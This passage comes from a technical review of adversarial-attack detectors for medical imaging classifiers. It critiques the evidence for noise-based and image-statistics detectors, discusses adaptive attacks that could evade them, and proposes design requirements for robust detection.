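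Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested chest X-rays, brain MRI and fundus images with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Across four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images on average, with 3.0% false alarms. With the transformer, it caught about 92%. These averages leave out attacks that failed. In a separate test on X-rays with the ResNet, which included every image, the detector caught 86.1%. It caught 98.0% when the test was limited to the 429 of 624 images with the most confident correct diagnoses.

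The paper concludes that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, but it tests no adaptive attacks and elsewhere claims only that making an attack resistant to noise is difficult. The attacks it did test were unusually easy for this detector to catch because they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This left the images so close to the decision boundary that a little noise could change the diagnosis back.

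They argue instead that the noise destroys the perturbation. But in the linear example from the start of this report, a perturbation of 0.01 shifts the score by about 1,505w, while their noise typically shifts it by about 12w. Noise that weak could reverse the diagnosis only if the attack had barely succeeded. Real networks aren't linear, so noise may do more damage in them, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

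An attacker could continue past the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier failed almost completely at a perturbation of 0.3/255, so a budget of 0.01 is more than eight times what such an attack needs. The attacker could also average the objective over random noise. Tramèr and colleagues did this against *The Odds are Odd*, a detector that also measures how noise changes a prediction, and reduced its detection rate to zero. The claim that no adaptive attack is possible has no experimental support, and the attack on this very similar detector contradicts it.

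### Statistics of the image itself

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from the image, including measures of how its energy divides between coarse and fine detail, the strength and direction of its edges, and its distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to label the image as attacked or clean. The method doesn't use the diagnostic classifier at all, so, like Joel and colleagues' detectors, it needs no access to that classifier's internals.

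On everyday photographs, Yang and colleagues report accuracies of 97.8% to 99.85% for attacks of the kind used in training and at least 86.2% for other kinds. In most tests on other kinds of attack, the AUC stayed close to 99% even where accuracy fell, so the scores still separated attacked images from clean ones, but the threshold was no longer in the right place. A threshold set on clean images alone might transfer better.

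Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that attacked and clean images are separable. They show that the total change in the 51 numbers is at least as large as the change in two of them. This is true of any list of numbers, and it holds even if an attack changes neither of those two. They then draw a dividing line between one clean image and its attacked copy, but a detector needs a single line that works for all images, which the proof doesn't provide.

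The main experiments don't include medical images or an attack aimed at the detector. An attacker could penalise unusual image statistics, much as HFC penalises unusual features. Small perturbations could also be harder to detect. In a test with attacks on vision-language models, accuracy was 98.2% with no limit on the perturbation but 86.8% with a limit of 16/255, and a limit of 1/255 is enough to defeat many medical classifiers.

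### Design requirements

These experiments support six requirements for a detector that has to withstand informed attackers, though not equally well.

| Requirement | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make features harder to move | Suggested | Compression improved every detector against HFC, but the attacks used approximate gradients |
| Read several layers, including early ones | Demonstrated on one fundus classifier | Shields that read only late layers failed against the informed attack |
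| Combine signals that are hard to satisfy at once | Conjectured | No medical study has tested this separately |
| Flag scores at both ends of the normal range | Suggested | HFC often makes Mahalanobis distances abnormally small |
| Train on camouflaged or other adaptive attacks | Demonstrated on everyday photographs, suggested on scans | Retraining raised the AUC under orthogonal PGD from 13% to 98% on CIFAR-10 |
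| Test the worst case | Demonstrated | Detectors with perfect scores against PGD failed completely against adaptive attacks |

The evidence is stronger for using early layers than for combining layers. Against the informed attack, layer 3 alone did almost as well as all four layers together (99.9% and 100%). The combination helped more against the original CW attack, where it raised the AUC from 87.6% to 93.6%. However, early layers react most to a new scanner, so a hospital might have to retrain a Shield whenever it changes equipment. Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

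Adding more detection signals doesn't help if one image can satisfy all of them. Suppose a feature must be at least 3 to change the diagnosis, and a detector accepts values up to 3.5. A skilled attacker will aim for a value between 3 and 3.5, and a second check that also accepts this range adds nothing. A check that accepts values only up to 2.5 would stop the attack, but it would also reject every real patient whose diagnosis depends on a value of 3 or more. Hardening can avoid this trade-off by preventing the attacker from producing values between 3 and 3.5, while images from real patients still produce them.

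Flagging both ends of the range helps mainly against camouflage designed without knowledge of the detector. Karkar and colleagues provide some support for this approach outside medicine. They set limits that excluded the 2% of clean images with the smallest total corrections and the 2% with the largest, and these limits detected some attacks without any training on attacked images.

Training on adaptive attacks protects only to the extent that those attacks resemble a real attacker's. The Shield and the detectors from Lapid and colleagues both seem weaker against small perturbations than large ones, so training should cover the whole range of perturbation budgets until the end instead of finishing at the largest. The next test of Medical Aegis should use orthogonal PGD at budgets from 1/256 to 16/256, with a closer approximation of JPEG, and count the attacked scans that both change the diagnosis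 and pass the detector at a fixed false-alarm rate.
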